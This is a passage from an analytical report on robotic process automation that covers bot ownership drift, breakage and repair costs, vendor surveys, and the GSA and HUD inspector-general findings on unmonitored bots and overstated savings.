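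An ordinary bot might need neither. The playbook scores risk on six factors, and agencies may decide that anything with 35 points or fewer needs no digital identity. If the invoice bot handled no personal data, reached only the internal network and affected only internal business, it would get 10 points for running unattended, 10 for a standard system account, and 5 each for its data, network access and output. The total is 35, so an agency could exempt it. The current version also defines a digital worker as software that uses AI or other autonomous decision-making, so it may not cover a bot that only follows fixed rules.

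Commercial software can tie a bot more firmly to its owner. SailPoint's *Robotic Process Automation (Bot) Identities* describes an "administrator" for each bot, equivalent to an employee's manager. The administrator can be a workgroup or a person with an identity in the same system. A workgroup remains when one member resigns, but each member may leave the bot to the others. For AI agents, Microsoft describes automatically transferring sponsorship to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. That keeps a current name on the record, but the manager may know nothing about the agent.

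### How fast the names go out of date

A hypothetical example shows how quickly ordinary turnover could produce drift. Three people share responsibility for each bot. Each has an assumed 15% chance of leaving the role in any year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces those who leave.

The chance that a given person is still in the role after three years is 0.85³, or about 61%. The chance that all three people are still in their roles is 0.61³, or about 23%, so about 77% of bots have lost at least one of them. Each person has about a 39% chance of having left, so about 6% of bots (0.39³) have lost all three.

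| Years since launch | All three still in role | At least one gone | All three gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 6% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% | 17% |

After three years, 71% of the bots have lost one or two of their three people, and software may not flag these bots. MuleSoft's *Reassigning RPA Assets*, a manual page for an RPA product, describes an email that administrators get when an asset loses its last assigned user. If all three people were assigned to each bot, such an alert would catch only the 6% of bots that have lost all three.

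The assumption of independence is doubtful because a reorganization can move all three people at once. If they always left together, 39% of bots would have lost all three after three years. The figure is the same if one person fills all three roles, as a citizen developer in a small department might. Separating the roles makes complete orphaning rarer, but it leaves more bots with at least one name out of date.

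Replacing people makes a large difference. If the organization checked every name once a year and filled every gap, 39% of bots would lack at least one of their three people just before each check, but only 0.3% would lack all three. This works only if managers actually check the names. If a manager confirms a list of fifty bots without reading it, the form gets a new date but any gaps remain.

### Whether orphaned bots were common

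Academic evidence on the downsides of RPA comes partly from accounting. In *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) interviewed professionals from various companies about its challenges and drawbacks, because most existing reports dealt with its benefits.

Eulerich and colleagues identified five challenges with RPA. Companies often use it as a "Band-Aid" instead of fixing the problems in their core systems. It can cause serious control and security issues. Companies misunderstand and understate its cost. It is complicated to govern. Companies can also lose process knowledge when they use it. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* adds that people can easily put bots into use without adequate oversight, which may lead to unauthorized activity and data breaches.

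Orphaned bots would fit under control or governance, though they are not one of the five. The finding about quick fixes may help explain them. A company that sees a bot as a stopgap until the new finance system arrives has little reason to decide who will own the bot in three years, and new finance systems are often late. Because the interviewers asked about drawbacks, practitioners were likely to mention some. Their answers show that they recognized these problems, but not what share of bots had them.

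Nobody seems to have published a count of orphaned bots in RPA fleets. The nearest figure is from the GSA OIG audit, which found that 8 of 56 custodians still had access to retired bots. That figure measures access people no longer needed rather than bots without an owner.

The claim that orphaned bots were common rests on indirect evidence. Consultants and interviewees describe confusion over who owned bots. Microsoft, MuleSoft and Automation Anywhere all document ways to reassign automations after a user leaves, and software companies seldom build such features unless customers need them. Staff turnover also makes some orphaning almost certain wherever nobody names a new owner when the old one leaves. This evidence is good reason to believe that orphaned bots were a regular problem, but it isn't enough to tell whether they made up 2% or 20% of a typical fleet.

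A company could estimate how many of its bots have lost their owners by comparing the names in its bot register with its personnel records. This would identify bots whose listed owners had all resigned, but would miss bots whose owners had moved to another department, such as treasury, and bots that had never been registered.

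## Why bots broke and what repairs cost

A bot without an owner can run for years only if the software around it stays the same, which seldom happens. Stephan Blasilli, who leads business transformation at a renewable energy company, told The Enterprisers Project that automations inevitably break and that any RPA program needs a plan for when they do.

### How a bot finds a field

The invoice bot has to find the right box before it can type an amount. Screen scrapers did this by position, for example by clicking 400 pixels from the left edge and 310 from the top. If the finance system's supplier adds a line above the amount box, a bot that works this way clicks in the wrong place. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), RPA reduces the problem by looking for a logical element of the screen, such as a text box with the internal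 name "amount". The bot can then find the box even if it has moved.

The bot now depends on the name. *Adaptive Automation* (2015) describes the same weakness in scripts that test software by operating its screens. A script can fail because a developer renames an object, changes its type or moves it into a different container. It can also fail because a link is reworded, a button gets rounded corners, a pop-up window appears unexpectedly or a page loads too slowly, though a clerk would hardly notice most of these changes.

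Other changes stop the bot before it reaches the form. If the security team starts requiring a code sent to a phone, a bot that has only a username and password can't log in. A website redesign can change every element at once. The Turkish municipality had this trouble with ministry websites.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the bot or produces an error that somebody sees. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) gives failed logins, missing folders and full disks as examples. The work is late and staff may have to do it by hand, but they know about the failure.

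In a silent failure, the bot keeps running but does the work wrong, as the bot that copied wrong exchange rates for a week did. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, describes another case at an investment bank, where a bot emailed trade confirmations to customers at the end of each day. The fields for the customers' addresses were empty.

Suppose an invoice bot always types the gross amount into the second box in the finance system, and an update swaps the boxes for the net and gross amounts. The bot now enters the gross amount as the net amount. Both numbers are plausible, so the system accepts the entry and the log records a success. According to *UFO2* (2025), changes as small as reordered buttons or relabeled menus can "silently break" scripts.

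Whether a bot fails visibly or silently depends partly on its developer. *Adaptive Automation* explains that when a test script can't find an element, most testing tools either abandon the whole test or mark that step as failed and continue. The invoice bot would leave an unfinished invoice for the accounts staff if it stopped, but it might save an invoice with a field missing if it continued.

The security review recommends that a bot log an error and move on to the next item in its queue. This works well for one odd invoice, but after a screen change every invoice may fail for the same reason, and the bot will work through the entire mailbox without entering anything. A rule that stops the bot after, say, five failures in a row would make the problem obvious. Silent failures need a different check, such as having the bot reopen each saved entry and compare it with the invoice. That check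 takes longer to build and run.

### What twelve real bots did

Most published claims about fragile bots come without measurements. An exception is *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023), which uses the processing times and success rates of 12 bots, ten in banking and two in personnel work. Seven completed more than 90% of their cases. The other five completed 82%, 69%, 57%, 19% and 5%.

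These bots aren't typical, because Průcha chose most of them for the trouble they were causing. The troublesome bots had only just gone live, and live systems can behave differently from the ones developers test on. The two bots chosen as good examples had run for more than two years, and developers had improved them several times. So some repair work comes soon after a bot goes live, before anyone has redesigned the screens it uses.

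Průcha wanted a quick way to find bots that need attention and tried measuring how much their processing times vary. One such measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In one sample of five cases, a bot took between 210 and 215 seconds each time, for a coefficient of about 0.01. Another sample, with an outlier added, had four cases of 166 to 182 seconds and one of 8 seconds, for a coefficient of about 0.47. Across the 12 bots, variation in processing time had a correlation of −0.91 with the success rate, so bots with more variable times tended to complete fewer of their cases.

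Twelve bots are a small sample, but the method takes little work because the times are already in the logs. It would probably miss silent failures, since a bot takes as long to type the wrong amount as the right one.

Průcha also writes that organizations very often spend more time maintaining bots than automating other processes. That claim is based on earlier research, not on the 12 bots.

### Eleven guidelines for easier maintenance

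Building a reliable bot takes much more training than building a simple one. EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016) estimates that most business users can automate a simple process after a day or two of training. An analyst needs at least two weeks in a classroom and then two to three months of supervised project work to build bots reliable enough for daily use. Repairs also take skill. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025) notes that when an application's layout changes, professionals may have to spend considerable time adjusting the scripts.

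In *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* (2020), Noppen, Beerepoot and colleagues looked for ways to reduce this work. They drew 29 possible guidelines from 26 academic papers, consultants' reports and web pages. They then interviewed staff at four Dutch organizations: Rabobank, a smaller bank they call BankX, the postal company PostNL and the city of Rotterdam. The interviews supported 16 of the guidelines and added ten new ones.

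The researchers then surveyed a panel of RPA experts about all 39 guidelines in two rounds, with 16 responses in the first and nine in the second. They generally counted a statement as agreed if more than 70% of the experts chose scores within the same three-point range on a nine-point scale. Of the 30 guidelines that remained, the researchers kept the 11 that concerned maintenance in organizations with a federated model.

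| Area | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Staff | Let capable departments build and maintain bots; give employees whose work changes a personal development plan |
| IT and software vendors | Choose an RPA vendor that suits the organization, not just the budget; explain RPA to the IT department; consult software architects when assessing a process; make arrangements with the vendors whose software the bots use |
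| Building and testing | Set common development standards; keep a library of reusable modules; check during development that builders follow the standards; have the CoE review each finished bot |
| Business partners | Share RPA knowledge with suppliers or customers |

Noppen and colleagues warn that maintenance can become a heavy burden as an organization adds bots, because the number of bots can grow quickly and poor preparation then causes more trouble. They mention an organization with more than a thousand bots that staffed a control room around the clock.

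The most direct way to keep bots from breaking is to get advance notice of changes from software vendors. BankX arranged for some suppliers to tell it about changes two months ahead, which gave its developers time to adapt the bots before the update arrived. It often couldn't arrange this for external websites.

A library of shared modules makes broken bots easier to repair. If 30 bots use the same module to log in to the finance system, a developer can repair them all by repairing the module. But a mistake in the module also affects all 30, and sharing works only where systems are alike. Differences between countries' systems mostly prevented sharing at the ICT company that Kämäräinen studied.

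The guidelines are sensible, but the evidence for them is agreement among experts, most of them academics. Nobody counted repairs before and after an organization adopted the guidelines. The guideline on sharing knowledge with suppliers and customers has even weaker support, since only 57% of the experts agreed on when to do it. None of the 11 guidelines covers how many people are needed to repair a fleet of bots, or when to stop repairing a bot and retire it.

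### How repairs crowd out oversight

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 100 bots, each of which uses three applications. Each application changes twice a year in a way that breaks the bot, so the company makes 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 repairs a year. At four hours each, the repairs take 2,400 hours a year.

Suppose three people look after the bots and each works 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 4,800. Repairs take half of that. The team must also build 20 new bots a year at 80 hours each, which takes another 1,600 hours and leaves 800 for oversight.

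Proper oversight would take 1,800 hours a year. Reading each bot's log for 15 minutes a week comes to 1,300 hours. Updating the documentation for half an hour after each repair adds 300, and spending two hours a year on each bot's owners and access rights adds 200. If the fleet grows by 20 bots a year and the team stays the same size, the gap between the hours needed and the hours available widens quickly.

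| Year | Bots | Hours for repairs | Hours for new bots | Hours left for oversight | Hours oversight needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 120 | 2,880 | 1,600 | 320 | 2,160 |
| 3 | 140 | 3,360 | 1,600 | None | 2,520 |

By the third year, repairs and new bots need 160 more hours than the team has. The team could build fewer bots, but it might neglect oversight first because nobody complains when logs go unread. In contrast, accounts payable calls within hours when the invoice bot stops, and a manager is waiting for each new bot. When the team neglects oversight, silent failures last longer, and each repair takes more time because the documentation no longer matches the bot.

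The team also puts off retiring bots, even though having fewer would reduce the repair work. At these rates, each bot needs 24 hours of repairs a year. Retiring one might take ten hours, because someone has to find its owner, decide who or what will do the work and remove its accounts. The company would recover that time in about five months, but a team with a queue of broken bots may never have ten hours to spare.

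The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With half as many changes and two-hour repairs, the first year's load would be 600 hours. Real repairs also come in bursts. If all 100 bots use the same finance system, one update could break them all on the same morning. If each repair took four hours, three people working full time would need more than three weeks to fix them, unless the bots shared a module that the team could repair once.

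### Surveys of broken bots

Companies with products to sell paid for the main surveys on how often bots break. Pega, which published *Survey* (2019), sells RPA and other process software. Tricentis, which sells software testing and RPA tools, commissioned the 2020 Forrester Consulting survey presented in *RPA Reality Check*. QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms' success in scaling RPA* gives that survey's sample size. Robocorp (2022) surveyed RPA users while promoting its own "Gen2" RPA.

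| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pega, 2019 | 509 decision makers in six countries | 87% had some bot failures: 44% a small amount, 37% a moderate amount, 6% quite a large amount |
| Tricentis, 2020 | 271 US decision makers | 45% dealt with broken bots weekly or more often |
| Robocorp, 2022 | RPA users in IT teams, number not given | 69% had broken bots at least once a week |

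Each sponsor had a reason to emphasize breakage. Pega's 87% figure later appeared in Digitalisation World's *Self-healing RPA*, which covered the launch of the company's self-repairing bots. About half of the respondents behind that figure reported only a small amount of breakage. In the same survey, 67% said that bots were more effective than they had expected, though 41% said that managing them took more time and resources than expected.

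The weekly figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many bots each company had. At the rate in the example above, a company with ten bots would have 60 failures a year, or more than one a week. A company with 100 bots that each broke once every two years would also have about one failure a week. Both companies would give the same answer, although the second company's bots would be 12 times as reliable.

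In Robocorp's survey, 41% of respondents said that fixing a bot took more than five hours, so four hours per repair is a plausible assumption.

An independent academic survey of breakage would be more useful, but none seems to exist.

### Surveys of stalled programs

Other surveys measured how many organizations had moved beyond a few bots. Deloitte, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt RPA, received 424 responses in 2017 to the survey behind its report *The robots are ready. Are you?* Only 3% of the organizations had 50 or more robots. Deloitte also reported that 63% had not implemented RPA as quickly as they expected, but only 32 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 20 people.

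The share of organizations using automation at scale then grew. Deloitte's *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019), a survey of 523 executives, found that 8% had more than 50 automations, up from 4% in 2018. ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* reports 13% among 441 executives in 2020. The later surveys counted machine learning and language processing along with RPA, so the broader definition may explain part of the increase since 2017. In financial services, PwC's *Smarter bots* (2019) found that fewer than 20% of respondents had reached enterprise-wide scale.

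A small fleet isn't necessarily a failure, since a company with eight useful bots may have no other tasks worth automating. Where companies did want more bots, Deloitte's respondents mostly blamed obstacles other than broken bots. Those who had implemented RPA in 2017 named process standardization as their top challenge, followed by support from the IT department. Fragmented processes were the top barrier among 479 executives in Deloitte's *Intelligent automation 2022 survey results* (2022).

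The newest survey is Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* (2026), which covers 951 companies and several kinds of automation, including RPA. While 37% of the companies aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, nearly 40% of those that measured the outcome saved 10% or less. Bain, another consulting firm, sells advice on automation programs. Its published results do not separate RPA from newer technologies or include how often bots broke, so they are further evidence of disappointing savings but not of fragility.

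### Where "30 to 50% of projects fail" came from

The best-known figure on RPA failure comes from *Get ready for robots*, by Chris Lamberton of EY, which says "we have seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail." EY does not give the number of projects, define failure, or explain how it arrived at the percentages. It also says that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so its consultants probably saw a higher proportion of failures than an ordinary sample would contain.

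The claim became stronger as people repeated it, going from a consulting firm's impression of first projects to a failure rate for all projects. A blog post by the RPA vendor UiPath, *Why Some RPA Deployments Fail. And What You Can Do About It*, dropped "as many as" and said that 30 to 50 percent of projects "initially fail", which suggests that they might succeed later. By November 2019, the summary of EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the figure to "an EY study". In 2024, *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?* (Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues) cited a 2019 book for the statement that about 30–50% of all RPA projects fail.

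The figure also has little to do with broken bots. EY wrote that the failures were no reflection on the technology, and its ten common mistakes include choosing the wrong process, lacking a business case and forgetting to decide who will run the bots. In its worked example, three mistakes extend a two-to-four-week project to between 10 and 15 weeks, and such delays give senior managers a reason to withdraw support. NHS England's *Sustaining RPA* also says that automation projects rarely fail for technical reasons, though it offers no data either.

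EY's figure is reasonable evidence that this large consulting firm saw many first RPA projects go badly in or before 2016. It can't be used to estimate how many RPA programs failed overall or how many bots broke once in use.

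## Monitoring rules that one agency never carried out, then deleted

GSA, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, never carried out some of its rules for monitoring bots. Its managers deleted those rules after auditors began asking questions. The managers chose to do this, whereas an overworked team can stop reading its bots' logs without anyone deciding that it should.

GSA was a surprising place for this to happen. It started its own RPA program in 2018 and founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice a year later. The community's chair, Gerard Badorrek, was GSA's chief financial officer, and his office built the bots for all of GSA except one IT office. In a letter introducing the community's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), Badorrek wrote that RPA "requires strong internal controls."

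### How the auditors worked

GSA's inspector general carried out the audit between October 2022 and March 2024 and published it in August 2024. The auditors checked whether the RPA program followed federal and agency security rules, rather than whether bots had caused damage. They describe no case in which a GSA bot corrupted records or leaked data.

In December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. The auditors examined the access records of all 24 retired bots. They chose 20 of the active bots by judgment rather than at random, and read the security plans for the 16 systems those bots used. They also interviewed the chief information security officer and the program's managers and staff.

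A sample chosen this way can't support an estimate for all 119 bots, but it did cover 16 of the 21 bot-used GSA systems that fall under the federal information security law. Anything true of all 16 systems' plans is therefore true of at least 76% of the plans for the 21.

The findings on monitoring are based partly on what the program's own managers told the auditors. The managers had little reason to invent failures, so their statements are fairly strong evidence.

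### Monitoring that never began

The policy in force when the audit began dated from March 2020. It required three checks on bots in live use.

The first was baseline monitoring, which compares what a bot does with a record of its normal behavior. An invoice bot might normally run for 20 minutes and read 200 messages. If it read 20,000 supplier records one morning, the monitoring software would alert the program's managers. GSA wanted an alert whenever a bot accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to. The program never developed the ability to do this.

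Custodians also had to review their bots' activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing. Managers told the auditors that nobody had ever given the custodians access to the logs. Any custodian who tried the review would have discovered this in the first week, so either the custodians didn't try, or they complained and nobody gave them access.

Finally, the program had to review each bot's security controls and activities once a year before approving it for continued use. It did not complete these reviews, which could have revealed that custodians couldn't open the logs.

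GSA checked bots much more thoroughly before they went live than afterward. Its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), the revised version of the policy, requires a project team to submit a narrated video of the bot at work, an extract of its workflow, data flow diagrams and a privacy assessment. A security officer reviews the package and enters the bot in an inventory. If developers later change the bot in a way that affects its approved security, they must submit it again. So GSA had a list of its bots and a record of who had approved them, but much less information about what they did once they were running.

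### Security plans that left out the bots

Each major federal system has a security plan, a document describing the system's protections, connections and data flows. If bots used a system, GSA's policy required that system's plan to list the bots and their data flows. GSA OIG found that none of the 16 plans met this requirement. Seven did not mention bots at all, and ten failed to list and authorize the accounts that bots used.

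People assess a system's security from its plan. Someone assessing the finance system would check the staff accounts and the connections to other programs, but would have no reason to look for an invoice bot that the plan doesn't mention.

GSA had added this requirement in November 2019, then dropped it in March 2020 for "simple" bots, those for which the answer to every risk question on a form is no. The auditors do not report how many of the 20 bots they reviewed were simple, so GSA's policy may have required fewer updates than the finding implies. But GSA does not seem to have raised this objection, and it accepted that the plans needed work.

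The chief information security officer and one of the security officials who had said they weren't responsible for other systems' plans later agreed that the RPA program should at least track whether those plans were updated. This division of labor is reasonable because the finance system's staff write its plan, but only the RPA program's staff know which bots log in to it.

### Access that outlasted the bots

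GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 retired bots. According to the auditors, the agency removed access on time for only one of them. Two custodians kept access for more than four months to a retired bot that had handled personal information, including Social Security numbers. Seven others kept access to a similar bot for almost ten months. When the auditors pointed out the eight custodians who still had access, the program promptly removed their access.

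GSA had not removed access for any of the thirteen developers who had worked on the retired bots. This included access to the bots themselves and to the systems the bots used, some of which held financial and procurement data. The program's director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when setting up the program.

The program also kept poor records of removing custodians' access. Managers requested removals informally, and some of the paperwork didn't name the custodians. For three custodians, the program could not produce documents confirming that their access had ended.

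The auditors counted 55 removals as late based on a 14-day limit in GSA's general access policy. GSA replied that the policy only requires someone to notify the account managers within 14 days. GSA seems to be right about the wording, because the auditors describe the rule the same way elsewhere in their report, and their response does not address the point. But four months and ten months are long delays under either reading, and the developers' access never ended.

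GSA also argued that it reduced the risk by disabling retired bots promptly. But the auditors were more concerned about the custodians' and developers' own access to the systems and data the bots had used, which disabling the bots did not address.

In June 2023, during the audit, the program created a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. The auditors objected that the process did not match the 14-day rule, left out developers and was not in the RPA policy.

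### How GSA changed the rules

Program managers and staff told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. The official in charge of security for the RPA systems said the program would remove or modify them. GSA published the revised policy in February 2023, four months after the audit began, with the approval of its chief information security officer.

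GSA OIG concluded that the revision eliminated all three monitoring checks. The new text still has sections headed "Bot Annual Review", but they require a yearly review of the bot's privacy assessment, and a review of its security package when the authorization for the whole RPA platform expires. For unattended bots, developers describe the expected running time, frequency and file use "where possible and practical." These descriptions could serve as a baseline, but the policy doesn't assign anyone to compare them with what the bot does.

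GSA also turned the instructions for updating security plans into "suggested actions," but not consistently. One paragraph still makes system owners responsible for verifying that their plans are up to date, but the appendix it cites leaves the updates to their judgment.

The policy's change record doesn't mention the deleted monitoring rules. The February 2023 entry lists a new questionnaire, edited content, and documentation requirements updated to match "current practices". The 2020 entry, by contrast, records that GSA had dropped a requirement for simple bots. An employee who relied on the change record would not learn that GSA had ever required weekly log reviews.

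The revision made GSA more compliant without changing how custodians monitored the bots. In January 2023, an auditor comparing the policy with practice would have found that custodians were failing to review logs every week. In March, the auditor would no longer have counted this as a failure, because GSA had deleted the rule.

The failures can be sorted by the three forms of oversight decay:

| Control | What the auditors found | What happened to the rule | Form |
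|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Program never developed it | GSA deleted it | Never put into practice, then withdrawn |
| Weekly log reviews | Custodians never had access to the logs | GSA deleted it | Never put into practice, then withdrawn |
| Annual reviews | Program did not complete them | GSA replaced it with a narrower review | Probably never put into practice, then partly withdrawn |
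| Security plans | None of 16 met the requirement | GSA made it optional | Not put into practice in the sample, then withdrawn |
| Custodians' access | Removed late for 55 of 56 | General access rule stayed in force | Never properly put into practice |
| Developers' access | Not removed for any of 13 | General access rule stayed in force | Never put into practice |

None of these is clearly a case where GSA followed a rule and later stopped. The annual reviews are the least certain case, because the auditors do not rule out that the program reviewed some bots in an early year. For the others, the problem was that GSA wrote rules without giving anyone the means to follow them. Reminding custodians of their duties would not have helped, because they couldn't open the logs.

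### Whether GSA was right to drop the rules

GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer agreed with the auditors' recommendations but only partly with their finding. They said the updated policy kept bots secure at launch and afterward. FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program* quotes their written reply, which attributed the agency's changes to the lack of federal guidance. They wrote that GSA had "intentionally iterated on our security protocols" as the program grew and had avoided any RPA-related security incidents.

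There is a reasonable case for dropping rules that nobody can follow. A weekly review that exists only on paper may lead senior managers to believe that someone is checking the bots, and deleting it at least makes the policy accurate. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advised agencies to match their controls to the risk. It also pointed out that bots are in one respect less risky than people, because they can only do what someone has programmed them to do. If security staff examine a bot before launch and again after each change, a weekly look at its log might add little.

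At 15 minutes per bot per week, reviewing the logs of 119 bots would have taken about 1,550 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. GSA claimed at the time that its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year, though its inspector general rejected that figure as unreliable in a separate 2023 audit. If the bots saved even a tenth of that, the time saved would have more than covered the reviews.

The agency also had alternatives to deleting the rules. The simplest was to give custodians access to the logs. Another was to automate the monitoring. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *RPA Playbook* describes large programs in which a central system collects the logs and alerts staff to abnormal activity. Such a system would probably have caught unusual volumes of data better than a custodian skimming a log, although it might have missed a wrong amount entered in the usual way.

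The auditors had written that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA's strongest technical argument was that its other safeguards made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake without the agency noticing. It added that no bot could delete or overwrite data unless someone had programmed it to. The auditors answered that they had taken the risk from the community's own guide and included it as background, not as a finding. They do not report testing the safeguards, so the audit does not establish whether GSA was right.

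Even if it was, those safeguards deal with only one kind of error. A bot that updates records has permission to overwrite them, and it can do so with the wrong values. The bot that copied the wrong exchange rates made that kind of mistake when a website changed after launch, so a pre-launch review could not have caught it.

The argument about federal guidance is only partly convincing. According to the community's playbook, no authoritative guidance existed specifically for giving bots credentials. But the playbook lists the broader claim, that no guidance existed for credentialing non-humans, among its "myths," because general federal rules on security and identity already applied. GSA also broke its own monitoring rules, and it didn't need federal guidance to know what those required.

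The absence of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because GSA was not carrying out the checks designed to detect them.

The auditors found that GSA had not done a comprehensive assessment before changing its rules. They objected that it had eliminated requirements as they brought each instance of noncompliance to managers' attention, though they did not ask it to restore every old rule. A proper assessment would have identified what each check was supposed to catch and whether anything else would catch it. Telefónica O2 had a measured error rate to justify dropping its check on orders, but GSA's managers gave the auditors no comparable evidence that their bots no longer needed monitoring.

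### How far one agency's experience applies to others

The GSA case is good evidence that an organization can have detailed rules, an inventory and expert staff and still leave its live bots largely unmonitored for years. It can't show how common this is, because the inspector general chose the program for audit based on the risks bots posed, and nobody has applied the same tests to a representative group of agencies.

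The failures may also have had less to do with bots than with GSA. The GSA Office of Inspector General writes in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) that it has criticized the agency since 2018 for lacking effective controls or not following the ones it has. Comparing the bots with ordinary software would help separate the two explanations, but the auditors did not do this. If GSA also took months to remove employees' access to other retired systems, the cause would be its general handling of accounts.

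GSA had also set itself unusually specific requirements, such as having custodians read logs every week. An agency without that rule can't violate it, even if nobody there has ever opened a log. A compliance audit could therefore make GSA look worse than an agency that monitored its bots just as little but had written fewer rules. This gives managers an incentive to keep their policies vague, which auditors can counter by also checking whether the rules are adequate.

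### Four recommendations still open

The auditors made seven recommendations. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), four were still open on March 31, 2026. GSA had originally planned to complete them by July 31, 2025, and had moved the date to August 31, 2026.

| Recommendation | Status on March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess the whole RPA policy, including its monitoring controls | Open |
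| 2. Create ways to enforce the policy and check that controls work | Open |
| 3. Require updates to security plans when approving bots | No longer listed as open |
| 4. Review existing security plans for bots' access | Open |
| 5. Make sure system owners consider updating security controls when approving bots | No longer listed as open |
| 6. Review the security controls in existing plans | Open |
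| 7. Create a full process for removing access to retired bots | No longer listed as open |

The three recommendations no longer on the list mostly involve writing procedures. GSA had already promised, in its reply to the audit, to reinstate the requirement that security plans cover bots. The open recommendations involve examining systems that bots already use, enforcing the policy, and deciding what monitoring the program needs. These take more work and are closer to the original problem, which was that nobody carried out the procedures GSA had.

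GSA's report does not explain the delay beyond stating that the work is in its "implementation stage." The agency's widespread staff cuts after a presidential order in February 2025 may have slowed the work, but neither GSA nor its inspector general says they did. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) confirmed in June that GSA did finish the work from the separate 2023 audit of claimed savings.

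## Bot counts and savings that nobody checked

GSA's claimed savings were estimates. A bot's log can record how many invoices it entered but not how long a clerk would have taken, so somebody has to estimate that time. They usually do this before the bot exists and may never check the estimate later. Inspectors found unchecked estimates at GSA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

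### The savings formula

The Federal RPA Community of Practice told agencies to multiply the number of staff who do a task by the hours they spend on it each week, and then by 52. Agencies were to do this while deciding whether to build the bot. An estimate can also start from a single case:

Hours saved per year = minutes per case × cases per run × runs per year ÷ 60

Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to enter an invoice, and the invoice bot will run 250 times a year and enter 40 invoices each time. The estimated saving is 6 × 40 × 250 ÷ 60, or 1,000 hours a year.

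Those 1,000 hours are the clerks' entire old workload, so they are the most the bot could save. Staff still have to handle exceptions, and somebody has to repair the bot when a screen changes. A better formula counts only completed cases and subtracts the time people spend on the bot:

Net hours saved = (minutes per case × cases completed ÷ 60) − hours spent on repairs and oversight

Suppose the bot returns 10% of invoices to staff and needs 24 hours of attention a year. In the second year, half the invoices start arriving through an online portal that the bot can't use. At the start of the third year, an update breaks the bot, and the clerks go back to entering all the invoices by hand.

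| Year | Invoices the bot completed | Hours on the books | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 876 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 426 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 13,500 | 3,000 | 1,302 |

In the third year the bot does nothing, but the company still counts it as saving more than half a person's working year. This can happen without anyone lying, because the estimate was reasonable when someone wrote it on the approval form, and after that people used it only to add up the program's total.

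The community's advice made this mistake easier to make. It recommended reporting hours saved once a program had about five bots, but introduced measures of utilization and error rates only for programs with 20 or more. One of its sample goals for new programs was 100,000 hours of annual capacity by the end of the first year, which a program could reach on paper by approving enough large estimates.

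Software can correct part of the problem by counting actual runs. Red Hat's *About Automation Calculator* describes a tool for IT automation, rather than RPA, that multiplies the manual time for a task by the number of machines covered in actual runs. An automation that never runs adds nothing to the total. But the manual time is still an estimate, so a generous one would inflate the savings counted for every run.

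### Fourteen bots at the housing department

HUD began its RPA program in 2018 and reported that, as of March 2022, it had 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. When HUD OIG asked the offices that were supposed to be using them, it found seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours, or 7% of what HUD had reported.

HUD OIG's figures for each bot account for the whole difference:

| Part of HUD's claim | Hours a year |
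|---|---|
| Three finished bots that nobody had yet used for live work | 11,300 |
| Two bots that offices had abandoned | 330 |
| Overstated savings from three billing bots | 999 |
| Savings that the evaluation supported | 1,015 |
| Total | 13,644 |

Two-thirds of the claim came from one bot, which was supposed to save 9,100 hours a year by summarizing reports on open financial obligations. It took about three years to develop, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. The office thought the bot might save 952 hours a year if anyone needed it again. HUD credited another bot with saving 2,100 hours by emailing a survey to grant recipients. The project's scope had shrunk and the expected saving had fallen to 24 hours, but HUD never changed its figure.

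The three billing bots were in use, but HUD had credited each with 500 hours, which was the estimate for all three together. HUD had also counted two parts of larger automations as separate bots. This inflated the number of bots but not the hours, because each part had its own estimate.

So HUD's main error was crediting bots with work they had never done, which had little to do with how long a task took. The chief information officer's staff relied on the program offices' initial estimates and had no process for measuring what the bots saved.

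The 1,015 hours are also an estimate, since they come from the bots' users rather than from logs. They may be too high, because one user said a bot gave inaccurate results and that the office might go back to doing the work manually.

HUD did not track what each bot cost, but it gave the evaluators partial figures for a few. It paid a contractor at least $489,885 for a bot to email employees who were late with their security training. The bot was expected to save 100 hours a year, so even after five years each hour saved would have cost about $980. HUD OIG thought the department's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job. Another bot, which cost at least $104,811, had no significant advantage over Microsoft's mail merge.

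### Why HUD did not notice

HUD's policy required the chief information officer's staff to monitor the bots' logs and assess each bot every year, but they did neither. The RPA system could store logs centrally but wasn't doing so, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew this. Without logs like the ones GSA's custodians could request, HUD's central staff did not know that offices had stopped using two bots, or that a third was doing live work in a test environment.

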